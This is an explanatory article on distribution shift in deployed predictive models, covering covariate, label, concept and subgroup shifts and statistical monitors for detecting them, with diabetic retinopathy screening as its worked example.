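# Distribution shift in deployed models: covariate, label and subgroup shifts, and how their size affects detection

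## What a distribution shift is and how a monitor is judged

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers tested a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. A predictive model takes what is known about a case, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a guess about something not yet known. Developers test it on past cases whose answers they already know. After a hospital or bank starts using the model, circumstances change, as when new equipment arrives or a disease becomes more common. Many such changes are harmless, but some make the model much worse, and the decline can go unnoticed because the model's answers look like its earlier ones. A monitor is a statistical procedure that compares incoming data with the old data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. How soon it raises the alarm depends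 heavily on the size of the shift, which can be defined in several ways.

The running example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the small blood vessels of the retina in people with diabetes. It can blind them, but treatment prevents the worst damage if the disease is found early. A clinic photographs the back of the eye, and a model grades the photograph from 0 (healthy) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Patients with a grade of 2 or higher go on to a specialist. Suppose one such model serves several hospitals, each with its own cameras and mix of patients. This setup is close to real practice. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) built and tested a grading model on 130,486 photographs from many hospitals to study how a manufacturer might notice shifts after such a product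 goes on sale. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes ARDA, a system that has screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu.

### Inputs, outcomes and risk

The input X is the photograph, and the outcome Y is 1 if the eye needs a specialist and 0 if it does not. The model f uses X to make a prediction f(X) of Y. The validation data come from a joint distribution P(X, Y), called the source distribution, and the data in use come from the target distribution Q(X, Y). Each gives the probability of every combination of photograph and outcome, so it covers both what kinds of photograph come in and how often each kind shows an eye that needs a specialist. A shift has happened when Q differs from P. The change may be in the photographs (covariate shift), in how often eyes need a specialist (label shift) or in the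 link between photograph and outcome (concept shift), and it may affect all patients or only one subgroup.

To measure how well the model does, one first fixes a loss ℓ, a penalty for each guess. In the simplest case the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, though a clinic might well charge more for a missed case than for a needless referral. The model's risk is its expected loss on a case from a given distribution:

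R(P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P,

and likewise R(Q) for the target. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is simply the error rate.

Developers don't know R(P) exactly, so they estimate it by the average loss on n validation cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the loss is between 0 and 1, the true risk exceeds this estimate by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. A thousand graded photographs and δ = 0.05 give a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so a model with a measured error of 8% has, with 95% confidence, a true error below 12%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use sharper bounds in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* and get a margin of about 2.5 points from a thousand cases in one simulation.

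This reasoning applies only to P, the distribution the validation cases came from. Ten times as many photographs from the old cameras would give a more precise estimate of R(P) but leave R(Q) as uncertain as before. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports that medical AI devices often do worse outside the clinical sites that supplied their data. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies of AI eye screening. Among gradable images, the models on average flagged 94% of diseased eyes and passed 89% of the others. The type of camera and the income level of the setting explained part of the variation between studies.

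A hospital can seldom track a model's error rate as photographs come in, because a photograph gets its true grade only when a specialist looks at it or at the patient, and screening is meant to save specialists' time. Patients at the diabetes clinics in the Indian programme had a photograph and an automatic grade but no full eye examination, so the clinics could not tell at the time if the model had missed a case. To check the system, Brant and colleagues had three ophthalmologists grade each image in random samples of about 400 images a quarter, drawn from all uses of the algorithm.

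When a model predicts events well in the future, labels (the true outcomes) may not exist when a monitor needs them, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates this delay. An alarm on falling precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are right) went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but never went off when they were a month late. However, the simulation ran for only 20 steps and the month's delay took up 18 of them, so the alarm had almost no time to detect the decline.

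Koch and colleagues therefore assume that a manufacturer will have new photographs from the hospitals but no labels, so a monitor can use only X and the model's output f(X). Many manufacturers don't plan even this limited monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

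### The errors of a single test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, H0, which the analyst gives up only on strong evidence. Dolin and colleagues separate two of them. Under the first, nothing has changed:

H0: Q = P.

Under the second, the data may have changed in any way at all, so long as the risk stays within a tolerance ε that someone has fixed in advance:

H0: R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ε.

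A shift is harmful if it makes the second hypothesis false. Tests of the first hypothesis are called two-sample tests because they check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. They can run on unlabeled photographs, but a test of the second hypothesis needs labels or assumptions strong enough to replace them.

What counts as a mistake depends on which of the two hypotheses the monitor tests. Suppose every hospital installs new camera software that tints the photographs slightly but leaves the model's grades as good as before. An alarm is then correct under the first hypothesis and false under the second. Koch and colleagues, who use the first, concede that a shift need not hurt performance, and they treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

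Once the null hypothesis is fixed, two probabilities describe a test:

- False-alarm rate: α = Pr(the test reports a shift, when H0 is true).
- Power: 1 − β = Pr(the test reports a shift, when the data come from a particular Q that violates H0).

α is usually set to 0.05. Power depends on Q and on how many cases the test uses, so a claim that a monitor has 90% power means little without the shift and the sample size. In simulations, researchers estimate power and the false-alarm rate by drawing many pairs of samples and counting how often the test reports a shift. They draw each pair from two different distributions to estimate power, and from a single distribution to estimate the false-alarm rate.

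### From one batch to a running monitor

These definitions suit a test that is run once, but the hospital will want to test a deployed model every week. If nothing changes all year, and each weekly test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Real systems often raise this chance further by testing many quantities at once. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, describes the resulting alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore the alerts or switch them off. Pooling the weeks and re-testing the accumulated data does not solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that an ordinary confidence bound, recomputed as each new case arrives, soon exceeds its nominal error rate, and that crude corrections for the repeated tests considerably reduce power.

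For monitors that run continuously, statisticians therefore use two other yardsticks. Let ν be the first case after the shift, and T the case at which the monitor raises its alarm. The average run length is

ARL = E[T], when no shift ever happens,

the number of cases one can expect to process before a false alarm. For the weekly 5% test it comes to 20 batches, or 20 weeks. The detection delay is T − ν, and its expected value is

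E[T − ν], given that T ≥ ν, so that false alarms before the shift do not count.

The expected delay can depend on ν, the time when the shift begins, so theorists usually take the worst case over ν. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the standard problem as minimizing this worst-case delay while keeping the average run length above a chosen minimum.

Making a monitor detect changes faster also makes false alarms more likely. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulate a stream of noisy values with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th value. The change is too small to see by eye. A monitor that raises the alarm when a running score passes 2 detects it 60 values later. A threshold of 1 would detect it much faster, but would also cause a false alarm at value 112. They add that a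 delay of 60 values means two months if the data come daily and one second if they come 60 times a second. The same delay in cases can therefore last much longer at a small hospital, where fewer cases arrive per day.

Xie and colleagues use "false-alarm rate" for 1/ARL, which is a frequency, whereas in testing the term means a probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas require the probability that a monitor *ever* raises a false alarm, however long it runs, to stay below δ. This is stricter than requiring a long average run, because a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

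Batch tests also have a delay, and increasing their power can't remove all of it. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) divides this delay into the time to fill a batch and the time to compute the result. Larger batches make a shift easier to detect but take longer to fill. If a hospital tests once a quarter, a camera that fails in the first week of January may not be checked until the end of March.

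### Three meanings of size

Power and delay both depend on the size of the shift, which researchers measure in three different ways. One is a distance between P and Q. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Suppose 90% of the source photographs come from camera A and 10% from camera B, and in use the split becomes half and half. Counting only the camera, the total variation is 0.4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

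KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. For the two cameras it is 0.51. With P and Q in the other order it is 0.37, since this measure is not symmetric. Its appeal for monitoring is that it equals the average evidence per case, as a log-likelihood ratio, that the data now come from Q.

The two distances can differ greatly. If 1% of the new photographs come from a camera C that never appeared in the source data, total variation is only 0.01, but the divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite because a single photograph from camera C proves that something has changed. Gibbs and Su (2002) collect the definitions of both in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* and warn that the choice of measure can strongly affect conclusions about how fast distributions converge. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information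 via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give infinite KL values as one reason to consider the squared Hellinger distance, which stays finite.

The size of a shift can also mean the share of cases it affects. If one hospital supplies 5% of the photographs and only that hospital replaces its camera, the share is 0.05. The other 95% of the data is unchanged, so total variation cannot exceed 0.05, however different the new photographs look.

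The remaining measure is the rise in error, R(Q) − R(P), and one inequality ties it to total variation. For a loss between 0 and 1,

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

This follows from a second formula in Gibbs and Su, by which total variation is half the largest possible difference in mean, between P and Q, of any function h with values from −1 to 1. If h = 2ℓ − 1, the difference in the mean of h is twice the difference in risk. A very small shift therefore cannot do much harm on average. But the inequality uses the distance between the joint distributions of X and Y, and a monitor without labels has only X. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Source Compression* (2014) states that the distance between the inputs alone never exceeds the joint distance, and that the two are equal if the distribution of the outcome given the input has stayed the same. If that distribution has changed, a small distance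 between photographs does not guarantee a small change in risk.

A large distance between distributions also does not imply a large rise in error. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example with two classes whose points form round clouds, centred at −2 and 2 on one axis, with a standard deviation of 1. Class 1 falls from 70% of cases to 30%, a total variation distance of 0.4. The best classifier for the old mix misclassifies 2.1% of the old cases and 3.0% of the new ones, so the shift is nearly harmless. If the centres are at −1 and 1 instead, the same change in the mix raises the error from 14% to 22%.

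A model's accuracy can also fall when the photographs stay the same. Suppose the hospitals decide to refer patients with mild retinopathy (grade 1) too. A monitor that compares photographs will raise alarms no more often than its false-alarm rate, because the photographs have not changed. But 3.2% of the gradable photographs in Brant and colleagues' sample showed mild disease, and a model that had correctly referred none of them would now be wrong about all of them.

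An average can also hide where or when errors occur. If the new camera at the hospital with 5% of the photographs raises the error there from 8% to 48%, the overall error rises by 2 points, which is within a tolerance of 5. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) judges a model by its running risk, the average since deployment, which can hide a recent rise in errors in the same way. After 50 weeks at 8% error and 10 weeks at 18%, the running risk is 9.7%, so a monitor with a 5-point tolerance should not yet raise an alarm.

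## Covariate, label and concept shift

How much a shift harms a model, and what a hospital should do about it, depends on which part of the distribution has changed. A joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

The version on the left starts with how often each kind of photograph comes in, P(X), and adds how likely a patient with such a photograph is to need a specialist, P(Y|X). The version on the right starts with how many patients need a specialist, P(Y), and adds what the photographs of each group look like, P(X|Y). The basic types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed:

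- Covariate shift: Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X).
- Label shift: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y).
- Concept shift: Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). In its pure form Q(X) = P(X).

These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y=1|X) = P(X|Y=1) P(Y=1) / P(X),

so if retinopathy becomes more common, a given photograph is more likely to belong to a patient who needs a specialist. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) as well, except where the photograph already settles the answer. It still deserves its own name, because the new class frequencies describe the whole change, whereas a general concept shift can alter P(Y|X) differently for every photograph. In a mixed shift both factors change, as when a hospital buys a new camera in the same month that it starts to take sicker patients.

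### Where the terms came from

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, trace the term "covariate shift" to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who used it in 2000 for a difference in the density of the inputs. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009), Amos Storkey defined the types of shift by how the data are generated. In his definition, covariate shift is a change in P(X) when the data come from a model of the form P(Y|X)P(X). Prior probability shift, his name for label shift, is a change in P(Y) when the model has the form P(X|Y)P(Y).

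Moreno-Torres and colleagues turned this into formal definitions that depend on causation. In their scheme, covariate shift occurs only where the inputs cause the outcome (their example is credit card fraud), and prior probability shift only where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Concept shift occurs when either P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed, or P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays fixed. The definitions at the start of this section leave out causation, so the type of shift depends only on the distributions.

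The survey was an attempt to clear up inconsistent terminology. It quotes one earlier paper that defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of the usual meaning, and another that gives two conflicting definitions. Its own closing summary mistakenly gives P(Y|X) instead of P(X|Y) as the factor that prior probability shift leaves unchanged. Storkey and Sugiyama, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, apply the term to any difference between training and test distributions, which is much broader than Storkey's later usage. The confusion persists in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which describes "concept drift" in one place as a change in the relation between patients' characteristics and the outcome, and in another as a change in the joint distribution, which would include every distribution shift.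 Checking a paper's equations is therefore safer than relying on its terminology.

### One model under three shifts

A small example shows how the pure types differ. Each photograph has a single feature, X, which is 1 if the photograph shows red spots (small bleeds) and 0 if it does not. In the source data, 20% of patients have spots. Among patients with spots, 80% need a specialist, and among the rest, 5% do. The model has learned to predict exactly these two probabilities. It refers patients with spots and sends the others home. The table covers 2,000 patients.

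| | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots, needs specialist | 320 | 560 | 640 | 240 |
| Spots, does not | 80 | 140 | 60 | 160 |
| No spots, needs specialist | 80 | 65 | 160 | 40 |
| No spots, does not | 1,520 | 1,235 | 1,140 | 1,560 |
| Share with spots | 20% | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| Share needing a specialist | 20% | 31% | 40% | 14% |
| Model's average forecast | 20% | 31% | 31% | 20% |
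| Accuracy | 92% | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 91% | 60% |

Positive predictive value is the medical name for precision. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Babic and colleagues describe a miscalibrated device that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have it. They point out that no single patient could reveal the fault, since an 80% forecast allows for one patient in five to be healthy.

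Under the covariate shift, more patients arrive with spots, but the chance of disease given spots, or given no spots, is unchanged. Both forecasts stay correct, so calibration and positive predictive value hold. Accuracy still falls, because the model is wrong for 20% of patients with spots and only 5% of the rest, and patients with spots now make up more of the total. Retraining on this one feature would not recover the two points of accuracy, because the forecasts are already right. However, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, warn that a model trained on limited data may fit well only where source cases were plentiful, so it may need adapting even though P(Y|X) has not changed.

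Under the label shift, the share of patients who need a specialist doubles. The model still flags 80% of them and still passes 95% of the others, because those two rates depend only on P(X|Y). But its forecasts are now too low for everybody: 91% of patients with spots need a specialist, and so do 12% of those without. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and the F1 score, two of the most common measures in medical image analysis, both depend on prevalence, so a score from the laboratory may not carry over to the clinic. The repair is cheap if one knows the new prevalence. Let w₁ = 0.40/0.20 = 2 and w₀ = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 be the ratios of new to old class frequencies. Each old forecast p then becomes

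w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)),

which turns 80% into 91% and 5% into 12%, with no retraining.

For the concept shift, suppose the hospitals tighten their rules and refer only patients with more advanced disease. The photographs are the same, but fewer of them now count as positive, and 40% of the model's referrals are unnecessary. Accuracy is about the same after all three shifts, 89% or 90%, but positive predictive value ranges from 60% to 91%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would know that something had gone slightly wrong, but not whether to leave the model alone, reweight its forecasts or collect new labels.

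### Which way causation runs

Any of the three is possible in theory. To judge which is likely, Schölkopf and colleagues start from the principle that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too.

When the input causes the outcome, the natural assumption is covariate shift. An example is predicting from a gene's sequence how a cell will splice it, that is, which pieces it will cut out and join. The splicing machinery is much the same across species, while the sequences differ. P(Y|X) describes the machinery, so it should stay the same when P(X) changes. When the outcome causes the input, P(X|Y) describes the mechanism. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7. If people start to write more 7s, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, which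 is label shift. According to *Causality for Machine Learning (2019)*, classifiers seem to predict causes from effects more often than the reverse.

Assuming the wrong kind of shift can lead to bad predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model that predicts pneumonia from a cough. In an ordinary month, a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic, pneumonia causes coughing as often as before, but a much larger share of coughing patients have pneumonia. A model that assumed covariate shift would still give those patients the old, low probability of having it.

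The argument supports only a presumption. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences both cause and effect, and Lipton and colleagues note that when one does, neither covariate shift nor label shift holds exactly. Mechanisms can also change, as with the tightened referral rules.

It can be hard to tell whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose that the image causes the label if editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. Editing a picture of a mole could change whether a dermatologist who looks at it writes "suspicious", but it would not change a laboratory's biopsy result for the same mole. In eye screening, the direction depends on how the label is made. If ophthalmologists grade the photographs, the photograph causes the label, but if a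 specialist examines the patient, the label stands for the disease, which caused what the photograph shows. Two monitors for the same clinic could therefore reasonably be built on opposite assumptions. Published examples also differ. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use medical diagnosis as their example of outcomes that cause inputs, while *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which follows their terminology, uses the prediction of labels from medical images as an example of inputs that cause outcomes.

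Castro and colleagues also split the general types of shift into finer ones for medicine. They add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the image records imperfectly.

| Type | What changes | Examples | Nearest general term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | The mix of anatomies | Age, diet, ethnicity | Covariate shift |
| Annotation shift | The label an image would get | Grading policy, graders' experience | Concept shift |
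| Prevalence shift | The frequency of the disease | Ratio of cases to controls | Label shift |
| Manifestation shift | How the disease alters the anatomy | Different visible signs of one disease | Conditional shift |
| Acquisition shift | How the anatomy appears in the image | Scanner, resolution, protocol | Domain shift |

They do so because the remedies differ. A good model remains valid after a population shift, provided the source data included the kinds of patient in the new population. Reweighting works for a prevalence shift. They see no clear fix for an annotation shift other than agreeing on the labels again, which may mean regrading some images. Several shifts can also occur together. In one of their examples, a research team trains a model on 3-tesla brain scans of mostly older patients, and clinics then use it on a broader population with 1.5-tesla scanners.

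A new scanner causes covariate shift only if an image with given features is still equally likely to show disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between scanners as a common cause of covariate shift, but they can also change P(Y|X). For example, if a new camera has a flaw that leaves red specks on photographs of healthy eyes, spots become weaker evidence of disease, and the shift is not a covariate shift.

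How a hospital collects labels can also make two datasets differ when the patients have not changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the problem in lending, where a bank learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved. Selection that depends only on the inputs can produce covariate shift, and selection that depends only on the outcome can produce label shift. Selection that depends on both can produce any type of shift, or several at once. In the source data of the example above, a hospital that learned outcomes only for referred patients would find that 80% of them needed a specialist, against 20% of all patients. It could track positive predictive value but would not learn the outcomes of the patients it sent home.

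### What unlabelled photographs can reveal

Without labels, a monitor can only compare Q(X) with P(X). In the table, the covariate shift and the label shift both raise the share of patients with spots from 20% to 35%. The concept shift leaves it at 20%, so the monitor can't detect it, just as it couldn't detect the decision to also refer patients with mild retinopathy.

The 35% could also arise with the frequency of disease still at 20%, if the flawed camera adds specks to healthy eyes so that 23.75% of patients who do not need a specialist show spots, instead of 5%. Among 2,000 patients, that gives 320 true positives and 380 false positives, so 35% show spots. Positive predictive value drops to 46% and accuracy to 77%. The same 35% is therefore consistent with a model whose referrals are right 91%, 80% or 46% of the time.

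Tasche (2023) explains formally that estimating the new class frequencies without labels is an ill-posed problem, because many joint distributions of inputs and labels share the same distribution of inputs. Unlabelled data alone therefore cannot identify the correct one. Researchers must first restrict the candidates, and causal reasoning is a popular way to do so.

A restriction can at least have testable consequences. If only label shift has occurred and the new prevalence is q, the inputs must follow

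Q(X) = q P(X|Y=1) + (1 − q) P(X|Y=0).

Under label shift, the new photographs must be a mixture of the two old groups in some proportion. With a single yes-or-no feature, this rules out very little, since any share of spots between 5% and 80% fits some q. Comparing whole photographs rules out far more. If the new ones all have a green tint that no source photograph had, no mixture of the old groups can reproduce them, so label shift alone cannot explain the change. But a good match does not prove label shift, because P(Y|X) could have changed in ways that the photographs do not show.

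### Recovering the new prevalence from a model's outputs

If we assume label shift, we can estimate the new prevalence from a model's outputs alone. Lipton and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia model on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months the model predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but in January this suddenly rises to 5%. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is even higher, because a model trained on data where pneumonia is rare will tend to predict "no" in doubtful cases.

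Their method, black box shift estimation, treats the model as a fixed function and needs no access to its workings. The output ŷ depends on the disease only through the image, and under label shift each group's images look as they did before. So the model flags sick patients and healthy patients at the same rates as before:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

The source data, which have labels, supply these rates. In the example the model flags 80% of patients who need a specialist and 5% of those who do not. If it now flags 35% of everybody, the new prevalence q must satisfy 0.35 = 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q), and so

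q = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40.

That is the correct figure for the label shift in the table.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source cases that belong to class j and are assigned to class i by the model. Let μ list the shares of new cases the model assigns to each class, and let w list the ratios q(y)/p(y). Then μ = Cw, and w = C⁻¹μ. The model can be biased, badly calibrated or inaccurate, because C accounts for its errors. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of Lipton and colleagues' estimator in 1966, in work on screening tests.

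The method requires three conditions. Every class in the new data must occur in the source data. C must have an inverse, which it lacks if the model flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate (the formula above then divides by zero). The shift must also be a label shift. This last condition is the most dangerous one to violate, because the calculation still returns a plausible number. It gives 40% for the covariate shift in the table, where the true figure is 31%, and 40% for the flawed camera, where the true figure is 20%. If a hospital reweighted its forecasts after the camera change, it would make them less accurate. It would tell patients with spots that they had a 91% chance of needing a specialist, when the real figure was 46%.

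A poor model also makes a label shift harder to detect, and the two-class case shows why. When prevalence changes, the share of flagged patients changes by

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (change in prevalence).

If a model flags 80% of positive cases and 5% of negative ones, a 20-point rise in prevalence raises the share it flags by 15 points. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the share rises by only 4 points. Random error in a share shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the weaker model needs at least 14 times as many photographs to show the shift equally clearly. For many classes, Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the estimated class weights w. The bound is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix C. σ gets smaller as the model comes closer to confusing two classes completely.

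They tested this on images of handwritten digits by removing a share of the 5s from the source data and comparing the model's outputs on source and target images. When they removed nothing, the false alarm rate stayed at the level they had set. When they removed half of the 5s, the test on outputs had more power than a leading test that compared the images themselves. When they removed 80% of the 5s, the test had much lower power with a network trained for one pass over its data than with the same network after five passes, and σ was also smaller after one pass. The digits are an easy case because the experimenters created the shift themselves and knew it was purely a label shift. For less certain cases, they propose reweighting the source images by the estimated w, much as in the remix equation, and checking whether they then resemble the target images.

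### Telling the types apart without labels

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues build a similar check into a full procedure that aims to classify a shift as prevalence shift, covariate shift or both. The procedure uses unlabelled new images and a labelled reference set from the source.

The procedure first checks whether anything has changed, using two kinds of test. One compares the model's output probabilities on old and new images, class by class. The other doesn't use the model. It passes the images through an encoder, a neural network that summarises each image as a list of numbers, and measures how far apart the old and new summaries are. The encoder is trained by self-supervision, which requires no labels. Both tests are used because they are good at detecting different changes. On 1,000 chest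 X-rays, the encoder test found every change in the mix of sexes or scanners but only 65% of the changes in prevalence. Output tests did better on prevalence and worse on the other changes. In the more detailed preprint, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance* (2024), output tests caught fewer than 5% of the changes in the mix of sexes on chest X-rays, as a pneumonia model's outputs need not change much when more of the patients are men.

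If either test reports a shift, the procedure goes on as follows:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the new images from the model's outputs, with a more recent relative of black box shift estimation.
2. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
3. Compare the encoder summaries again. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, a covariate shift is present. Compare the model's outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, report both shifts, and otherwise report a covariate shift alone.

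Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure in three settings. The first used a pneumonia model on chest X-rays from Spain, taken on two scanners. The second used a model that grades breast density in four classes on mammograms from the United States, taken on six scanners. The third used a diabetic retinopathy model on retinal photographs from the United States, India and France, taken on equipment ranging from high-quality cameras to phones. They created each shift by resampling, for example by raising the share of pneumonia cases from 4% to 20% or cutting one scanner's share of the images from 42% to 25%. For each shift, they drew 200 batches and counted how often the procedure correctly identified the type of shift.

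With batches of 500 images (or 250 mammography exams of four images each), it identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. Larger batches helped, and the preprint reports that it identified 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images, including an average of 100% on the retinal photographs when site and prevalence changed together. These are good results for a method that uses no new labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had thought mixed shifts "impossible to solve", although identifying a shift is easier than correcting for it.

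Using the procedure in a clinic calls for caution. Step 3 treats a non-significant difference as no difference, so in a small batch a mixed shift with a subtle covariate part can pass for a pure prevalence shift. The prevalence estimate in step 1 assumes label shift, so a new scanner can distort it, just as the flawed camera distorted the earlier one. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and they suggest adding recorded data such as age and sex.

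The procedure also has no category for concept shift. It will normally miss the tightened referral rules. If a flawed camera makes healthy eyes look diseased, the procedure would probably report a covariate shift, which wrongly implies that P(Y|X) has not changed.

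## Shifts confined to subgroups

Many changes affect only some patients, such as when one hospital replaces its camera or one clinic starts to take in older people. Researchers use "subgroup shift" for two kinds of change. In a subgroup composition shift, the shares of the subgroups change while the data within each subgroup stay the same, as when one hospital doubles its intake. In a within-subgroup shift, the data or the outcomes change inside one subgroup while the rest of the population stays the same, as when one hospital's camera develops a fault.

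*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) uses "subgroup shift" to mean a change in how common the subgroups are. In its example, a manufacturer validates an eye-screening model on many sites and devices, but the model then runs mostly in hospitals with poorer equipment. The paper's formal definition is wider and covers any change that keeps the new images within the range of the old ones, including some shifts within a subgroup.

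*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) represents both kinds of shift by writing the source as a mixture of groups, P = Σ α_g P_g, and the target as Q = Σ β_g Q_g. It calls the shift inter-group if only the shares change, from α_g to β_g, and intra-group if only the distributions within groups change, from P_g to Q_g.

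Whether a shift counts as a within-subgroup shift or a composition shift depends on how finely one divides the population. Jo and colleagues created a within-subgroup shift in a set of bird photographs by training on waterfowl and testing on seabirds, all within the group "waterbirds on a land background". If each type of bird were its own group, the same change would be a composition shift. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses this nesting to explain why a model's average prediction has moved. It attributes parts of the movement to changes in shares, including shares within subgroups, such as the fraction of employed loan applicants who earn under $50,000. In one set of breast cancer data, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25 points lower in later cases than in those from January 1989. A change in the share of a single subgroup, defined by one feature of the cells,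 explained most of the drop.

### How subgroup shifts relate to covariate, label and concept shift

The effect of a composition shift on the whole population depends on what distinguishes the subgroups.

| Subgroups differ in | Example of a change in shares | Type of shift overall |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | More patients need a specialist | Label shift |
| Something the photograph always shows | Camera B takes more of the photographs | Covariate shift |
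| Something the photograph does not show, but which affects the label | A hospital with a different referral rule grows | Concept shift |
| The outcome and the camera together | Diseased eyes no longer come mostly from camera A | Neither covariate nor label shift |

In the third row, P(Y|X) can change even though nothing changes inside any subgroup. Suppose hospital A refers patients from grade 2 upwards and hospital B from grade 1, and their photographs look alike. If B supplies 10% of the photographs with mild (grade 1) disease, 10% of those photographs count as positive. If B's share grows to 30%, 30% count as positive, although neither hospital has changed its rule.

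For the fourth row, suppose 20% of patients need a specialist. In the source data, camera A took 80% of the diseased eyes but only 20% of the healthy ones, so half of its photographs show disease, compared with 6% of camera B's. Later, the hospitals divide both kinds of patient equally between the cameras, and 20% of each camera's photographs show disease. The prevalence has not changed, so this is not label shift. But the type of camera used to be evidence of disease and no longer is, so P(Y|X) has changed for any photograph whose diagnosis is uncertain. This rules out covariate shift. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses a case like this to show the limits of both standard assumptions.

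A shift within a subgroup can be of any type. *TPO* (2026), on training language models from human preferences, divides within-group change into changes in the inputs and changes in the preferences given those inputs. But the type can look different once the data are pooled. If retinopathy becomes more common only at hospital B, the result is label shift within B. In the pooled data, a larger share of the diseased eyes now comes from B, so P(X|Y) changes too unless diseased eyes look the same at both hospitals. Black box shift estimation would then be valid for B's patients alone but not for the pooled data.

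### How the rest of the population dilutes a shift

Let a subgroup make up a share π of all cases, so that

P = π P_group + (1 − π) P_rest.

In a composition shift, the share becomes π′ and the two distributions on the right stay fixed. Subtracting the old mixture from the new one gives

Q − P = (π′ − π)(P_group − P_rest).

In a within-subgroup shift, the share stays fixed and P_group becomes Q_group. The term for the rest cancels, which leaves

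Q − P = π (Q_group − P_group).

A constant factor can come outside the total variation, so for a within-subgroup shift

TV(P, Q) = π TV(P_group, Q_group).

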